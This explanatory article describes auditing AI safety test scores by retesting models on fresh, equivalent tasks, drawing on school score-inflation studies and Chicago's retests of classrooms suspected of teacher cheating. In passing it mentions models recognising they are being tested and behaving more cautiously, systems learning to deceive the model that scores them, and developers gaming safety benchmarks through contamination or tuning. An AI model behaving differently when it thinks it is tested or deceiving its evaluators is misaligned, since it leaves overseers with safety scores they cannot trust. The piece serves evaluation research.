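# Detecting inflated AI safety scores by retesting on fresh, equivalent tasks

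## What an audit test is and why a safety score might need one

An audit test measures something a second time to check the result of an earlier test. Education researchers use audit tests on school exams, and engineers run comparable checks on cars. The method also suits language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when a developer offers a test score as evidence that its model is safe.

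Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only if it refuses at least 95% of the harmful requests on a certain test. The model refuses 96 of the test's 100 requests. An outsider who has never seen those requests then writes 100 new ones to the same description, and the same model refuses 85. The developer may have trained the model on the original requests, knowingly or not, or the outsider may have written harder ones. It matters which explanation is right, because the 11-point drop means the model complied with nearly four times as many harmful requests, 15 instead of 4.

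The test with the 95% rule is the *official test*, the assessment whose result has consequences for the party tested. A company's own test counts if the company has tied a release to the result. The outsider's set is the *audit test*, a second assessment of the same thing, built or run independently. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) uses "audit test" more narrowly, for a test with low or lower stakes that covers "a reasonably similar domain of achievement".

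Ideally the two tests are *parallel forms*, meaning two versions built to one specification, so that it should not matter which one the model takes. Real pairs of safety tests can fall far short of this. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests, and picked out four datasets that all seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average. On the fourth, HarmBench, the same models passed 67%. That difference is more than twice the one in the invented case, yet it gives no reason to suspect any developer. HarmBench wraps about a quarter of its requests in longer scenarios, and another quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text, which is rather different from asking for help with a weapon. When Stewart and colleagues fitted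 statistical models to the answers, a single underlying tendency to refuse could not explain them.

Here, *safety score* means any result that people take as evidence that a system is safe. The definition has to be broad because test developers use the term for quite different quantities. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety tests, lists one "safety score" for strict non-leakage of information, another for personalised safety and a third for medical safety.

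### The audit gap and its sign

The *audit gap* is the official result minus the audit result, with the sign arranged so that a positive gap always means that the official result was the more favourable one:

$$G = d\,(S_{\text{official}} - S_{\text{audit}})$$

Here $S$ is a score, and $d$ is $+1$ on tests where a high score is favourable and $-1$ where a low score is. In the invented case, $d = +1$ and the gap is $96 - 85 = +11$ points.

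The factor $d$ is needed because a higher score is better on some safety tests and worse on others. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of up to 192 language models to eight tests of safe behaviour, where a higher score is better. An answer scores 1 if it is the one the test rewards, which is generally a refusal on the tests built from harmful requests.

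Dangerous-capability tests instead measure what a model *could* do, such as break into a computer network, so greater skill is a worse result. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may count as worse by this standard than its much weaker predecessor GPT-2, which cannot produce a weapon design. An official score on these tests is therefore suspicious when it is too low. If a model solves 20% of hacking tasks on the official test and 35% on the audit test, the gap is $-1 \times (20 - 35) = +15$ points, meaning the model looked less dangerous on the official test.

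An evaluator can also easily produce a low score by giving the model too little time or no tools. The score then understates the model's skill, a problem specialists call under-elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to use test methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, for instance by adapting its computing time, tools and prompts.

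A model can have a favourable score without being safe. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which scored well on HarmBench tended to score badly on a test that rewards answering harmless requests (the correlations for HarmBench and a similar test were between −0.67 and −0.77). A developer could therefore raise a refusal score by making the model refuse more of everything. The score would probably rise on fresh harmful requests too, so the audit gap would stay near zero. This sort of audit test checks whether a result holds beyond one set of questions, but not whether those were the right questions to ask.

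Other researchers measure a related gap without writing new tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares an AI agent's score when it can use a shortcut with the score its intended ability supports. In five paired cases, the shortcut raised the score by between 0.447 and 1.00, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest difference came from a set of science tasks, where the shortcut was access to the answers. This method requires someone to have already found the shortcut. An audit test can show a gap even if nobody knows what went wrong with the official test, which is its main advantage but also makes its results hard to interpret.

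### Inflation, contamination and gaming

*Score inflation* is the part of an official result that does not carry over to other tests of the same thing. It is one possible explanation when an evaluator observes a gap between the official result and the result of another such test. The term comes from education, where Koretz and Béguin use it for the part of a rise in scores that pupils' mastery of the subject would not justify.

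Scores can inflate because a test is only a sample. Daniel Koretz (Education Week, 2008) compared it to a political poll, in which a small group of voters stands in for the whole electorate. Sampling does little harm until something depends on the score, which gives teachers a strong incentive to concentrate on the sampled content and neglect the rest. A poll would fail in the same way if the candidates knew in advance whom the pollster would call. AI safety tests are vulnerable to the same problem because most of them reuse the same sample for each model. Of the 210 tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 186 use fixed, predefined data.

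Koretz and Béguin give the idea a more exact form. They treat a test score $S$ as a function of many *performance elements* $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, which are all the separate things that affect how someone does on the test or that matter for the conclusion people draw from it. The weight of an element in the test is the sensitivity of the score to it:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_i}$$

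Each element also has an *inference weight*, its importance for the conclusion. People can rarely specify these weights precisely, but how they compare with the test weights matters more than their exact values. Some elements matter for the conclusion but never appear in the test, such as requests in a language that a refusal test omits. Other elements affect the score but are irrelevant to the conclusion, such as a stock phrase that happens to recur in the test's requests. Scores inflate when improvement is concentrated on elements with large test weights and doesn't extend to other elements that the conclusion depends on.

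Preparation can cause this in two ways. Koretz and Béguin use *reallocation* to mean shifting effort towards the material that the test samples, at the expense of other material that matters. Pupils may really learn the sampled material, but their total score is misleading. *Coaching* exploits unimportant details of the test. Their example is a preparation book for a Massachusetts mathematics test, which noted that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers and advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who follows this advice gets the marks but learns little about triangles.

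A language model's score can also be inflated by *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in its training data, whether by accident or design. Developers train models on so much of the internet that, as Yu and colleagues note, a model may already have been trained on test questions that were supposed to be new to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers also fit a model to a test without training it on the questions, when they run the test repeatedly and adjust the model's training settings in response. Each time they use the test to choose between two versions of the model, the choice passes on a little information about what scores well on the test.

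None of this requires bad faith. *Gaming* is deliberate action to improve the official result without improving what it is meant to measure. Some authors use the word more broadly. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), for example, counts as "metric gaming" cases where a system learns during training to deceive the model that scores it, which can happen without anyone intending it. The narrower sense is more useful for describing what a developer did. A company that knowingly trains on a leaked test is gaming it. If its web crawler picked up the same questions unnoticed, the model would be contaminated and its score inflated, but the company would not have gamed the test.

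### What can produce a gap

A positive audit gap has at least seven possible causes.

- Chance alone can separate two scores, since each test is a limited sample of questions, and Koretz told the Harvard Graduate School of Education that small differences in scores often mean nothing.
- The audit test may be harder than the official one, even if both follow the same description.
- The test conditions may differ, and Yu and colleagues warn that even minor changes to a prompt can substantially affect safety judgments.
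- Accidental contamination may have given the model prior sight of the official questions.
- The developer may have prepared the model narrowly for the official test, through reallocation, coaching or repeated tuning.
- *Test recognition*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may lead it to behave more cautiously on the official test than on an audit test that looks like ordinary use.
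- Someone may have falsified the official result, a danger that grows with the stakes, according to IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement*.

Several of these can act at once, sometimes in opposite directions. If the outsider in the invented case had written requests that were 11 points easier for the model than the original ones, the same inflation would have produced two identical scores. A gap of zero is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The audit score may also be inflated if the preparation that helped on the official test helps on the new questions too.

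### Why the account begins with schools and cars

Developers' duties and release decisions increasingly depend on test results. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block a release (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

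There is still little experience of what happens to AI safety scores under that kind of pressure. American schools and European carmakers, however, have had consequences attached to their scores for decades. From 1987, outsiders compared schools' official scores with results on another achievement test, and from 2001, others compared cars' official fuel consumption with consumption on real roads.

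In 2010 Koretz and Béguin cited several studies in which school test scores were greatly inflated. They saw this as a case of Campbell's Law, which the social scientist Donald Campbell set out in 1979. It says that the more heavily people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more the number is open to corruption and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. They did not conclude that schools should stop using tests, since even a distorted system can do more good than harm.

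The comparison between pupils and AI models has limits. Pupils who know that the audit test does not count may not try, and those who sit one test may differ from those who sit the other. An evaluator with access to the right version of a model can give both tests to exact copies of it, which removes differences between test-takers. The scores could still differ because one set of questions is harder, or because the model can tell which test is the official one.

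## Schools from 1987: checking accountability scores against a second test

In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, noticed that his state's third-graders ranked at the 65th percentile on a commercial achievement test, where 50 was supposed to be the national average. This was surprising because West Virginia had the second-lowest income per head in the country. He wrote to all 50 states for their results. His *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (1987) reported that no state was below average overall at elementary level, and that 82% of the 3,503 school districts with results were above average.

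This is possible because "average" meant the average of a norm group, a sample of pupils whom the publisher had tested once, often years earlier. Everyone can score above a past average, and publishers said this had happened because pupils had improved. In 1988, Education Week reported a study by the publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill, in which pupils tested in 1987 scored 14 percentile points higher in mathematics than a comparison group from 1981. But the gain was on one of the tests whose scores Cannell doubted, so it can't show whether pupils knew more mathematics or had got used to the test.

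Cannell blamed inaccurate norms and schools that had worked the unchanging test questions into their lessons. California, Maine and Wisconsin, which varied either the questions or the schools they tested, reported no improvement in the previous year, while every state that reused a commercial test reported gains. In 1986 Washington, D.C. replaced a 17-year-old test with a newer edition, and elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. However, newer norms may explain part of that fall, and scores in Arkansas rose when it changed tests. Cannell could not tell these explanations apart because he had no second test of the same pupils.

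### Giving pupils the old test again

Daniel Koretz and three colleagues made that comparison in a large, poor urban district, which they promised not to name. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) calls the district's two tests B and C. Both were off-the-shelf multiple-choice tests. The district used Test C until 1986 and then switched to Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

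In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986, roughly the level of a typical pupil a few months into fourth grade. The median fell to 3.7 when the district introduced Test B, then rose to 4.3 by 1990. On Test C, the median school scored only 3.83 in 1990, about four months of schooling below its 1986 level, even though the official Test B results suggested that the schools had recovered.

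About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. After the researchers adjusted for the age of the norms, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile in mathematics on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

The researchers also gave two other audit tests, each to a different sample of pupils. One was a parallel form of Test B, which pupils took a few weeks after the official test. The other, an alternate test, covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Because these questions might be harder for any pupil, the researchers also gave the alternate test in two other districts, where Test B did not carry high stakes, and used those results to adjust for difficulty. The table shows the audit gap for each test in national percentile points.

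| Audit test | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Test C, which the district had dropped | +16 | +4 | +13 |
| Alternate test with other question formats | +15 | +7 | – |

The parallel form showed almost no gap, while the other two tests showed large ones in mathematics. Pupils did about as well on new questions of the same kind, so they can't simply have memorised the questions on the district's form. Their preparation seems to have carried over to tests built like Test B, but much less to other tests of the same subject. The researchers would have missed the inflation if they had used only the parallel form.

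This evidence has some weaknesses. Fewer than 140 pupils took the parallel form, and they were stronger than the district as a whole. The reading results were also less consistent than the mathematics results. The gap between Tests B and C in reading was small, even though reading scores on Test C had dropped by about four months of schooling since 1986. Changes in the pupil population probably don't explain the declines. Test C scores did tend to fall further in schools whose minority enrolment had grown, but average minority enrolment had hardly changed.

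### The national test as an audit

Most later studies used an existing test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. Koretz and Béguin explain that it covers a broad range of material and that schools rarely prepare pupils for it. Researchers could not use it to check individual states' scores until the states allowed comparisons between them. Their chief school officers agreed to this in 1984 after long resistance, according to Education Week, and a pilot produced the first state results in 1991.

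A state's own test and NAEP use different scales, so researchers usually compare changes in scores rather than the scores themselves. If a state's test rises by 0.10 standard deviations over two years and NAEP rises by 0.02, the audit gap in the trend is 0.08. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a rise of 0.08 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Comparing changes cancels out any constant difference between the tests, such as one being harder.

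Koretz and Béguin cite studies that found large inflation in Kentucky (Koretz and Barron, 1998) and Texas (Klein and others, 2000). Jacob (2007) found that state trends exceeded NAEP trends by an average of 0.08 standard deviations every two years across four states in the 1990s, and Ho (2007) found the same average across 26 states between 2003 and 2005. If the gap grew at that rate for ten years, it would reach 0.4 standard deviations, enough to make a pupil at the 50th percentile look like one at the 66th.

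### Three objections

States write their tests to match their own curricula, while NAEP follows a national framework. A state that teaches its curriculum better may therefore improve more on its own test than on NAEP without any inflation. After the No Child Left Behind Act tied consequences for schools to state tests, a panel convened by NAEP's governing board concluded that any growth at all on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests also differ in format, difficulty and other ways.

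Koretz and Béguin reply that this confuses the state's test with what it is supposed to measure. The test is meant to show how well pupils do mathematics, whatever the question format, so a gain that disappears in another format is a problem for the score. This seems right about format but doesn't settle the question of content, because a state may have good reasons to teach topics that NAEP leaves out. The 1991 alternate test is better evidence here, because researchers matched it to the district's test and curriculum and still found a 15-point gap in mathematics.

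Pupils may try less on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and his colleagues included the parallel form mainly to check this. It didn't count either, so if low effort explained the 16-point gap on Test C, scores on the parallel form should have fallen too. They accepted that the check was imperfect, because practice on the official test could have raised scores on the parallel form and hidden some loss of effort. But the two effects are unlikely to have cancelled out in all three subjects.

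The NAEP comparisons have a different defence, since a constant lack of effort does not affect a trend. But effort can change over time and vary with the type of question. Koretz and Béguin describe a trial in high schools where most pupils left the difficult written questions blank. The risk that low effort distorts the comparison is therefore greater with older pupils than with the third-graders of 1991, and greater when the audit test requires more writing than the official one.

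Richard Phelps argues that researchers have wrongly blamed high stakes for inflated scores, and that lax security inflates scores whatever the stakes. His *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010) points out that all but one of the tests in Cannell's data carried no direct consequences in law for pupils, teachers or schools. Districts bought the tests and ran them without outside supervision. Staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same form for years and even do the scoring. Phelps also objects that the 1991 study did not identify its district or tests.

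Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "high stakes". The researchers Phelps criticises counted newspaper publicity as high stakes, while he reserves the term for consequences set by law or regulation, such as losing a job or a diploma. But he agrees that administrators used the scores to advertise their own performance. Under either definition, administrators had a reason to want higher scores, and weak test security let them raise the scores.

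The parallel form is a stronger reply, at least for the 1991 district. If teachers there had leaked the questions or corrected the answers, pupils should have done worse on a form that the researchers brought in themselves. Phelps is right that outsiders can't check the result, but the researchers had reasons for keeping the district secret. Another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared the political damage of being identified. Phelps's argument also applies to Cannell's data, which can't separate cheating from narrow teaching. Either would raise the official score more than the audit score, so researchers in Chicago later retested classrooms specifically to find cheating.

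### Audit items inside the official test

A separate audit test is often unavailable when needed. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades and does not run every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, which place audit items inside the official test. Pupils answer both kinds of question in one sitting, so they have less reason to try harder on one than on the other.

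Some audit items cover important material that the test normally leaves out. Others cover the usual material in an unfamiliar style, such as an algebra problem presented in words when the test has always used a graph. The test's designers compare results on the audit items with results on the ordinary ones. If pupils improve only on the ordinary items, the official score is probably inflated.

Deciding when to add the audit items is difficult. Including them from the first year, before teachers have learned the test's patterns, puts audit and regular items on one scale while scores are not yet inflated. But designers don't yet know which shortcuts teachers will find, and teachers may spot the audit items too.

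If designers wait a few years, they can aim the audit items at shortcuts that appear in preparation books, but by then the scale may be inflated. Testing programmes keep scores comparable from year to year by repeating some questions, called linking items. If coaching has made these questions easier for pupils who have not learned any more of the subject, the statistical model overestimates those pupils' ability. When the same pupils then do badly on the new audit items, the model overestimates how hard the items are, which hides some of the inflation. Designers can still compare schools, since inflation will probably be worse in some than in others.

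Researchers can also give both kinds of item to pupils somewhere that doesn't use the official test, and measure the difference in difficulty. This avoids relying on a scale distorted by coaching, but it costs more and needs help from schools that gain nothing from it. Pupils may also not try hard on a test that doesn't count for them.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials of this method. The trials used mathematics tests in three grades, in cases where earlier research had already documented inflation. The audit items worked as expected in many instances, despite severe biases that made inflation harder to detect. This is encouraging, but the items did not always work, so an audit that finds no inflation does not prove that scores are sound. The trials also provide little evidence about how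 often the method would raise false alarms, because they covered only cases of known inflation.

### How much one state's gap can show

All of these comparisons involve measurement error, and for a single state the error is very large. In *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared two-year changes in state test and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, for reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. They kept only periods in which a state's test had stayed comparable and excluded 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic, which left 628 pairs of trends.

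They treat each observed change as a true change plus an error:

$$\hat\delta_N = \delta_N + e_N, \qquad \hat\delta_T = \delta_T + e_T$$

Here $N$ stands for NAEP and $T$ for the state test. On average, the state trend exceeded the NAEP trend by 0.051 standard deviations per two years, or 0.047 in the periods since 2015. In those later periods, NAEP scores fell by an average of 0.018, so state scores rose by an average of 0.029.

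The gap is roughly half of what Ho and Jacob found, and Reardon and colleagues do not attribute all of it to inflation. It may partly reflect that state tests match state teaching more closely than NAEP does. Since 2015 the gap has been larger in reading (about 0.06 in both grades) than in mathematics (0.026 in grade 4 and 0.041 in grade 8), the reverse of the pattern in 1991. Some states' English tests cover skills that NAEP's reading test does not, so differences in content may explain more of the gap in reading.

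NAEP's own trends are noisy because it tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. The reliability of a trend is the share of its variation between states that reflects true differences:

$$\lambda_N = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta_N)}{\mathrm{Var}(\delta_N) + \mathrm{Var}(e_N)}$$

The reliability of NAEP trends is only 0.45, so more than half of their variation is error. State tests cover nearly every pupil, but each new form is linked to the last through a limited number of repeated questions, and states do not publish the error this introduces. Reardon and colleagues estimated that error from how much trends differed between grades in the same state, after subtracting an estimate of the true differences based on NAEP. They put the reliability of state test trends at 0.49 to 0.61.

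Error also makes two tests appear to disagree more than they do. The estimated correlation between true state and NAEP trends since 2015 was 0.58 before the researchers allowed for linking error, and between 0.74 and 0.83 afterwards. So states that improve more on their own tests generally improve more on NAEP too, even though the state tests exaggerate progress on average.

In one subject and grade, a single state's test could rise by 0.05 more than NAEP because of error. The typical error in the state's NAEP change alone is 0.047, almost exactly the size of the average gap between the two tests' gains. Adding the estimated linking error brings the typical error in the gap to between 0.07 and 0.08. If these errors follow a normal distribution, a state with no true gap would show a gap of at least 0.05 about a quarter of the time, and a state with a true gap of 0.05 would show no gap or a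 negative one just as often.

The same figures imply that only about 18% to 31% of the variation between states in the observed gap is real, so a ranking of states by audit gap would mostly reflect error. Averaging over subjects, grades and periods helps, which is why the national figure is far more reliable than any one state's. Following a state for longer also helps, because a persistent gap accumulates while the error from NAEP's sampling does not. But only 64% of state tests stayed comparable for even two years, so long comparisons are often impossible.

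A state's inflated score can still be useful. Reardon and colleagues show how to predict the true NAEP change from the state test alone, by discounting most of the difference between the state's result and the average. Since 2015, each extra 0.10 of gain on a state test has predicted only about 0.026 more on NAEP. If a state reports a gain of 0.129, which is 0.10 above the average, the method predicts a NAEP gain of just 0.008. The typical error of these predictions is 0.033, smaller than the 0.047 error of NAEP's own estimate, and using both tests together reduces it to 0.027. The method depends on the relationship between the two tests staying stable. It predicted the changes of 2022 to 2024 well from earlier data, but did worse for 2015 to 2017 and 2017 to 2019.

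## Chicago, 2002: retesting classrooms to find teacher cheating

To tell cheating apart from narrow teaching, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used Chicago pupils' individual answers to predict which classrooms had teachers who cheated. The school district then retested many of those classrooms, along with others the economists had no reason to suspect, to check the predictions.

Chicago's pupils took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics, every May. From 1996 the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could close a school that failed to improve. Schools received the papers a week or two before the exam. Afterwards, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which made it easy to change answers.

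### How the method picks out suspicious classrooms

Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) applies the method to exams from 1993 to 2000. The first step is to look for scores that jump one year and fall back the next. This pattern suggests cheating because pupils keep at least some of what they learn, while a changed answer sheet doesn't help them on the following year's exam.

The economists ranked each class's average gain against all other classes in the same subject, grade and year, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest. They then ranked the same pupils' gain in the following year and combined the two ranks:

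$$\text{SCORE} = r_t^2 + (1 - r_{t+1})^2$$

Here $r_t$ is the rank of this year's gain and $r_{t+1}$ the rank of next year's. Suppose a class's gain this year is larger than that of 95% of other classes, but its pupils' gain next year is larger than that of only 10%. Its SCORE is $0.95^2 + 0.90^2 = 1.71$. If the pupils instead make average progress in the second year, as they might after a year with an excellent teacher, the SCORE is only 1.15.

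The second step looks for odd answers. From each pupil's other test scores and background, a statistical model estimates how likely that pupil was to choose A, B, C or D on every question. Four measures then compare the real answers with what one would expect:

- Identical blocks: how unlikely is the most surprising run of consecutive questions on which a group of classmates gave the same answers? If 15 pupils in a weak class all get the last five questions right, which are usually the hardest, the run is very suspicious. Ten bright pupils getting the first five right is not.
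- Overall similarity: how alike are the pupils' answers across the whole test, especially their unexpected ones?
- Uneven similarity: are the answers extremely alike on a few questions but normal on the rest? Pupils' answers can be alike because they had the same lessons, but a teacher who alters selected questions should make those questions stand out.
- Hard questions right and easy ones wrong: how far do the pupils' answers differ from those of other Chicago pupils with the same total score?

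The economists ranked every class on each of the four measures, squared the ranks and added them up. Squaring gives extra weight to the most extreme classes.

Neither a score that jumps and then falls back nor an odd pattern of answers proves cheating, because both can arise by chance. But in honest classes the two should be largely unrelated. Jacob and Levitt measured how often scores jumped and fell back in classes between the 50th and 75th percentile for odd answers, then projected that rate onto the classes with the most suspicious answers. The actual rate in those classes was far higher, and they attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated on any given test, and that 3.4% to 5.6% cheated on at least one of the four tests (one in reading and three in mathematics).

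The estimate assumes that without cheating the two signs would have stayed almost unrelated even among the most extreme classes, and nobody can observe this directly. When the economists shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating, so the calculation alone doesn't create the pattern. Shuffling also removes the effect of shared lessons, so they checked for that effect separately. If shared lessons explained the odd answers, the questions on which classmates agreed most should often have tested the same skill, such as fractions. This was no more common in suspicious classes than in others.

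The method misses a lot of cheating. The economists tested it by altering real answer sheets as a crude cheat might, correcting the same few consecutive questions for many pupils. It caught only 4% of cases when they corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, and fewer than 60% when they corrected six answers for half the class. When they instead simulated a very good teacher whose class had gained as much as it would from the six corrected answers, the method wrongly flagged 2% of classes. Cheating on any one test is rare, so even with this low error rate, a district that acted on the statistics alone would risk accusing some of its best teachers.

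### The retest

By 2002, Chicago's school district had been retesting classes for years. Until shortly before then, it chose them at random. If about 5% of classes cheated, a random hundred would include only about five that had. The district then focused on the classes with the largest gains, but those might have had good teachers. Philip Hansen, the district's chief accountability officer, told the Chicago Reporter that pupils rarely scored as well on a retest, partly because it didn't count for them. A principal had complained to him that the district had retested one teacher's class three years in a row and confirmed its gains each time.

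In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of the district, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose the classes to retest. They could not yet know whether a class's gain would vanish the next year, so they had to rely on the gain itself and the students' answers (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002).

The district retested 117 classes, including 76 where cheating was suspected. In 51 of these, pupils had made large gains and given odd answers. Another 21 had odd answers without large gains, perhaps because a weak teacher had cheated to make the class look average. The remaining four were included because of anonymous tips, and the statistics alone would not have flagged them. For comparison, the district also retested 17 classes with large gains but ordinary answers, and 24 that the economists chose at random from the rest.

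Pupils took a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the first. Specially trained district staff gave the retest, guarded the answer sheets and told pupils that the result would not affect them. However, schools may have seen some of the questions before, because between 1993 and 2000 the district had only three versions, which it used for the main exam, retests and summer school. A teacher who had coached pupils from an old copy could have raised their retest scores too, which would hide some of the inflation.

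The table gives the reading results in standard score points, the exam's own scale. A pupil typically gains about 15 points in a school year. Both gains in the table use the spring 2001 exam as the baseline.

| Group | Classes | Gain on official exam | Gain on retest | Audit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and odd answers | 39 | 28.8 | 12.6 | +16.2 |
| Odd answers only | 20 | 16.6 | 7.8 | +8.8 |
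| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | 19.4 | +6.8 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | 21.1 | −0.5 |
| Random (reading and mathematics pooled) | 24 | 14.5 | 12.2 | +2.3 |

The prime suspects lost more than a year's progress within a month. They had appeared to gain about twice the Chicago average of 14.3 points, but on the retest their gain was slightly below that average. The classes flagged only for odd answers fell by 8.8 points, which left them with about half a year's progress. The 17 high-gain classes with ordinary answers did slightly better on the retest. A few extreme classes don't account for the difference, since more than 80% of the prime suspects fell by more than seven points, the largest fall in any of those 17 classes.

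The mathematics results were weaker. The prime suspects fell by 10.7 points, the classes suspected only for odd answers by 10.5, and the high-gain controls by 3.3. The prime suspects still showed a gain of 19.3 points since 2001, more than the district average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt suggest two reasons. A class they suspected on one of the three mathematics tests had to retake all three, so the average included some honest results. They had also selected classes partly for large gains, which would tend to include classes that had really improved.

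The retest also showed which odd answer patterns best predicted a fall in scores. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong fell by about 10 points more than classes with no such pattern, roughly as much as the other three measures predicted together. Identical blocks of answers predicted the fall less well, and uneven similarity predicted almost nothing. The economists had weighted all four measures equally, so a better version of the method would rely much more on the hard-and-easy measure. It might perform differently in ordinary classes, because the retested ones were far more suspicious than usual.

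### What the control groups rule out

A class with an unusually high score has often been lucky as well as good, so it tends to score lower on any second test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It should affect the high-gain controls too, because the economists picked them for their large gains.

In reading, the prime suspects' official gain was 8.2 points larger than the controls', which could by itself have led to a larger decline on the retest. But it explains no more than about two points of the 16.7-point difference between the two groups' changes, because each extra point of official gain went with only about 0.2 points of extra decline, after allowing for the answer patterns. In mathematics, the two groups had similar official gains, 30.0 and 28.8 points, and the suspects still fell by 7.4 points more.

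The random classes address the objection, which researchers had also raised against the 1991 study, that pupils don't try hard on a retest that doesn't count. If pupils everywhere had stopped trying, scores in the random classes should have fallen sharply, but they fell only 2.3 points. That figure also includes any difference in difficulty between the two versions and the benefit of a few more weeks at school, which applied to every class.

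Cheating explains both the odd answers on the original exam and the fall in scores on the retest. It is possible that pupils in the suspect classes tried less on the retest than pupils elsewhere, because they were more likely to be struggling at school and a test without consequences may have meant less to them. But for this to explain the fall, effort would have had to drop sharply mainly in the classes that had given odd answers, while pupils in the other classes kept trying.

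The selection of classes for the retest may also have biased the results. District staff chose the classes from a longer list provided by the economists, and they limited the number at any one school after principals objected. A few principals and parents refused to allow a retest. If cheating was more common at the schools that refused, the results understate it.

The control groups can't show that the high-gain classes had learned as much as their scores implied. If a Chicago teacher had coached pupils for the style of the Iowa test, their gains could have held up on the retest, just as inflated mathematics scores held up on the parallel form in the 1991 study. Jacob and Levitt call the high-gain group "good teachers", which goes further than the evidence. They acknowledge that much of the gain on high-stakes tests does not appear on other tests that seem to measure the same skills.

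The retest also doesn't show how a class cheated. The class's score would fall whether the teacher had changed the answers, read them out or taught the questions from a leaked copy of the test. The district therefore needed other evidence before it could punish anyone. Retesting an AI model would leave similar doubt about what its developer had done.

### Investigations and dismissals

The district investigated the 29 classrooms where scores fell the most, by an average of more than a year's progress across the subjects retested. Its staff visited the schools and examined erased answers. Pupils change answers for many reasons, but Hansen told the Chicago Reporter that he saw it as a sign of cheating if at least 90% of the changes were from wrong to right.

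Punishment had been very rare until then. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one disciplinary case over this exam in the previous decade, while the school board's chief attorney remembered two. One was at Clay Elementary in 1996. Education Week reported that a district investigation there found pupils had practised on the same version of the test they later took. The attorney said proving cheating usually required an eyewitness.

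After the 2002 retests, the district fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. That is far fewer than the number of classrooms under investigation, perhaps because it is hard to prove who changed an answer. In *To Catch a Cheat*, published in Education Next, the economists wrote that a preliminary analysis of the 2003 exams suggested that cheating had declined. Teachers may have been deterred, but those who had read about the method could also have learned to cheat less conspicuously.

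The Chicago data also bear on Phelps's argument that lax security, rather than high stakes, inflates scores. Jacob and Levitt found evidence that both matter. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the estimated rate of cheating by 0.43 percentage points, and a rule holding back low-scoring pupils raised it by 0.65 points. These are large increases on a base rate of 1.1%, and cheating did not rise significantly in classes one standard deviation above average. Teachers who ran the exam for their own pupils, and so had more opportunity to cheat, were about 50% more likely to do so.

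### Atlanta: erasures and confessions

In Atlanta, state investigators followed up an analysis of erasures and obtained confessions from school staff. By 2014, according to Education Week, 178 educators had faced discipline and prosecutors had indicted 35, including the former superintendent, Beverly Hall. According to a 2011 opinion piece in Common Dreams, the state's report accused Hall and other officials of lying to investigators and ordering the destruction of draft reports from earlier inquiries.

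Erasures and confessions can identify who changed the answers, but unlike a retest, they don't measure what pupils would have scored honestly. An audit test might even have been misleading about the cheating. Duncan, by then the US education secretary, said in 2010 that the district's large reported gains on national tests should not go unrecognised whatever the investigation found. A district can really improve and still cheat on its official test, so gains on other tests don't rule out cheating.

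### India: the same questions under supervision

Chicago's method is designed to find a few cheating classes among many honest ones. Singh (2020), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, found that inflated scores were normal in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh's tests, which cover about seven million pupils a year in grades 1 to 8 of every government school. The results do not formally affect teachers' pay or promotion, or whether pupils move up a grade.

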